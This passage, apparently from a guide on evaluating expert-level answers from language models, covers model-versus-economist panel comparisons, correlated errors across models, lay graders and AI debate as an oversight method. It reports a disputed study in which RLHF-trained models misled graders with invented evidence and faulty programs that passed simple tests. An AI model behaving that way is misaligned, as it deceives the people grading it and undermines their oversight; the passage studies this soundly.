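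The models gave the panel's most common response to between 45% and 65% of the propositions. Individual economists gave it 52% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models did better than that. This doesn't make the models better economists, because someone who always reported the most common response would score 100%, while an economist with a good reason to dissent would lose marks. A panel's votes are an answer key for what the profession thinks, which is close to what an expert-level answer needs, provided that the answer also reports the disagreement.

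The models chose "strongly agree" only 0.1% of the time, compared with 13.1% for the economists, or 16% excluding economists who gave no opinion. The models' reasons sounded more confident than their votes, so Gürdal and Torul suspect that training on human ratings taught the models to avoid strong answers. To measure how confident the reasons sounded, they used a program to compare the meaning of each one with five sample justifications, one for each point on the scale. By this measure, "strongly agree" had an average probability of 22.3%.

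That second figure is less convincing. The measure gave each of the five points between 13.9% and 24.2%, close to the 20% each would get from a measure that couldn't tell them apart. It also agreed with the panel less often than the models' plain votes did. For the best-matching model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, agreement was 65% with plain votes and 38% with the measure. The models clearly avoid the strongest label, but it is uncertain how much conviction they leave out. Either way, mild wording and stated confidence are both poor guides to whether specialists consider a question settled. The models' stated confidence averaged 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for the economists.

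The models did worse on propositions that divided the economists. Their errors seemed to grow over the years, but about three quarters of that trend disappeared once Gürdal and Torul accounted for how divided and uncertain the panel was. The scoring explains part of this, since the most common response means little when votes are spread out. On contested claims, an examiner could instead ask the model to estimate how the panel voted. If six of ten aerodynamicists reject the Kutta condition for a rounded edge, the correct answer is that most reject it but a large minority accept it, rather than simply "agree" or "disagree".

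### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Panels of specialists are expensive, so people often ask several models and trust the answer they share. A 2026 study of classroom ratings shows why this is risky. Sixteen models read transcripts of American primary-school maths lessons and rated the teaching, including how well teachers dealt with pupils' mistakes. Expert observers had rated the same lessons, and the researchers also had estimates of how much the pupils had learned.

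The models' ratings resembled one another more than they resembled the experts'. Pooling the models' ratings often made them worse, and ratings on which the models all agreed were often less closely related to pupils' learning than single models' ratings. Giving more weight to models that did well on a test of teaching knowledge didn't help either. Pupils' learning is a noisy standard, however, and the experts' own ratings had rank correlations with it of only 0.02 to 0.12.

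The researchers also divided the models' errors by source. In an analysis of seven aspects of teaching, roughly half of the variation in error came from the lesson and the aspect, regardless of the model or prompt. The models share these errors, so changing the model doesn't remove them. But the size of the shared part depends on which aspects are included, and it was only about a fifth for the four aspects the researchers selected for the main study.

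Models also share errors on questions with a known answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is little evidence that the group knew the answers, because if 15 models guessed at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right almost 99% of the time.

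Models make the same mistakes partly because they learn from much of the same text. If most web pages tell the equal-transit story, every model that reads them has the same reason to repeat it. Suppose that all models fall for the same popular error on a share $t$ of questions, and that each has an independent chance $q$ of getting any other question right. If there are two possible answers and $M$ models all agree, the chance that they are right is

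$$\frac{(1-t)\,q^M}{(1-t)\,q^M + t + (1-t)(1-q)^M}$$

Suppose $t = 0.1$ and $q = 8/9$, so that each model alone is right 80% of the time. When five models agree, they are right 83% of the time, barely better than one model. If their errors were all independent, the figure would be 99.9%. When twenty models agree, they are right only 46% of the time, because at least one of the twenty usually gets an ordinary question wrong, and so complete agreement more often means that they share the popular error. Questions don't divide this neatly for real models, but the example shows why adding models can't remove an error that they share.

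Choosing models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that model judges were about as correlated across companies as within one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more than models from different companies. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed six of 46 hard science questions, though that sample is too small to estimate how common such failures are.

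Agreement between models still helps to rule out mistakes they don't share. *LLMs as a Jury* explains that the right answer wins a vote more easily when the wrong answers differ, but that voting can't reduce the error rate below the share of questions on which every model gives the same wrong answer. The surprisingly popular rule is meant to get below that limit but has done poorly with models. An examiner can estimate the limit by including settled questions on which the popular account is wrong and counting how often all the models give the same wrong answer.

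An ordinary user learns more when models disagree than when they agree, because the disagreement shows what to look up. For example, one model might answer that the Kutta condition fixes the lift of a rounded wing, and another that specialists dispute this.

### Graders who are not specialists

When no specialist is available, laypeople have to grade the answers. Training a model on their ratings, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), could make its answers more convincing without making them more correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small models, one answering questions about long passages and the other writing programs.

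After the training, graders approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, but correctness barely improved. In one version of the reading task, graders accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers, up from 41.0%. On the programming task, they accepted 18.3 percentage points more of the wrong answers. The reading model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and the programming model to write faulty programs that passed the graders' simple tests.

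Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute these findings. They report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy for a model to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no support for the original claims, though they acknowledge that they have only partial evidence that the corrections overturn the findings. Whether ordinary training on approval makes models more misleading is therefore an open question.

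Even before the disputed training, the graders misjudged over 40% of the original model's answers. They would have misjudged 50% by guessing. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 3,700 words, far more than most people can read in that time. An examiner who uses lay graders should first measure their error rate on answers that specialists have already marked.

One way to help lay graders is debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser, who argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, where Claude Opus 4.5 argued over claims about little-known technologies. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after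 it. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which isn't a significant change.

The debate group started below the chance level of 50% and finished only slightly above it, so some of its gain may be a return towards chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a clearer benefit with claims about COVID-19. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser.

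Carro and colleagues got their best result by weighting people's votes by confidence, which gave the right answer 45.8% of the time before the debates and 65.3% after them. Individual judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards added almost nothing. When models were the judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance.

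A chatbot that gives one answer and defends it resembles the single adviser, except that the adviser is told to be wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, and so became less accurate. Adding a second adviser may not help. In preliminary tests on programming problems in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), another one-sided argument didn't reliably replace a critic who checks the answer.

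Style also influences graders when they judge debates. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that changes in how one side argued shifted the verdicts of 369 people towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right.

Debate is also limited as a way to get expert-level answers because it only chooses between the answers the debaters give. If both debaters argue from a textbook account of lift, the judge never hears about the dispute over rounded edges. A lay grader can ask a separate copy of the model which conditions or exceptions the answer leaves out, then check an outside source for the ones that would change the conclusion. The copy may miss the same things as the model, so the outside source matters more than the copy's criticism.

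### What to report

The same model can look expert or mediocre depending on which methods people tried and who graded the results, so a report should give enough detail about both for a reader to judge the results. The example uses the invented model from earlier sections, with some details added.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact version, thinking on, no web search |
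| Questions | 100 unpublished questions on aerodynamics, by three specialists |
| Default score | 40 expert-level answers (95% interval 31 to 50) |
| Methods tried, including failures | Five prompts, more thinking, article openings, fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations |
| Best score from one method | 67, from fine-tuning; 46 for the copy trained only on style |
| Best score known to be reachable | 76, counting every question that any condition answered well more than half the time |
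| Recovered share | 27 of 36 points, or 75% |
| Graders | Two aerodynamicists who worked separately, didn't know the method and disagreed on 9 answers |
| What the graders judged | Errors and missing essential points, not preference |
| Questions never answered at expert level | 24 |

A user who adopts the fine-tuned model can expect a score of about 67. The higher score, 76, combines successes from several conditions, and no single condition achieves it. The test settings also matter. Gürdal and Torul report that they used one prompt and left optional thinking off, so readers can tell that the 45% for Grok 4.1, the lowest-scoring model, applies to that set-up and may be well below the model's best.

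Conclusions about the 24 remaining questions need careful wording, because failing to elicit an answer doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge. One reason is that a model can fail repeatedly by chance. Ten independent failures in a row are compatible, at the usual 5% level, with a 26% chance of success per attempt, and a hundred failures with a 3% chance.

Those limits apply only to the prompt the examiner used. Another method may work where the first failed, as happened with Oak in the auditing game. Graders can also miss a success. If they don't know about the dispute over rounded edges, they may think an answer is confused when it describes that dispute.

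The evidence that a model lacks the knowledge is stronger when several different methods fail, the model can't pick the true point over an expert-sounding false one, and the same methods work on similar questions. It is strongest when the finding appeared after the model's training data ended. Without such evidence, the report should say that none of the listed methods produced an expert-level answer to those 24 questions.
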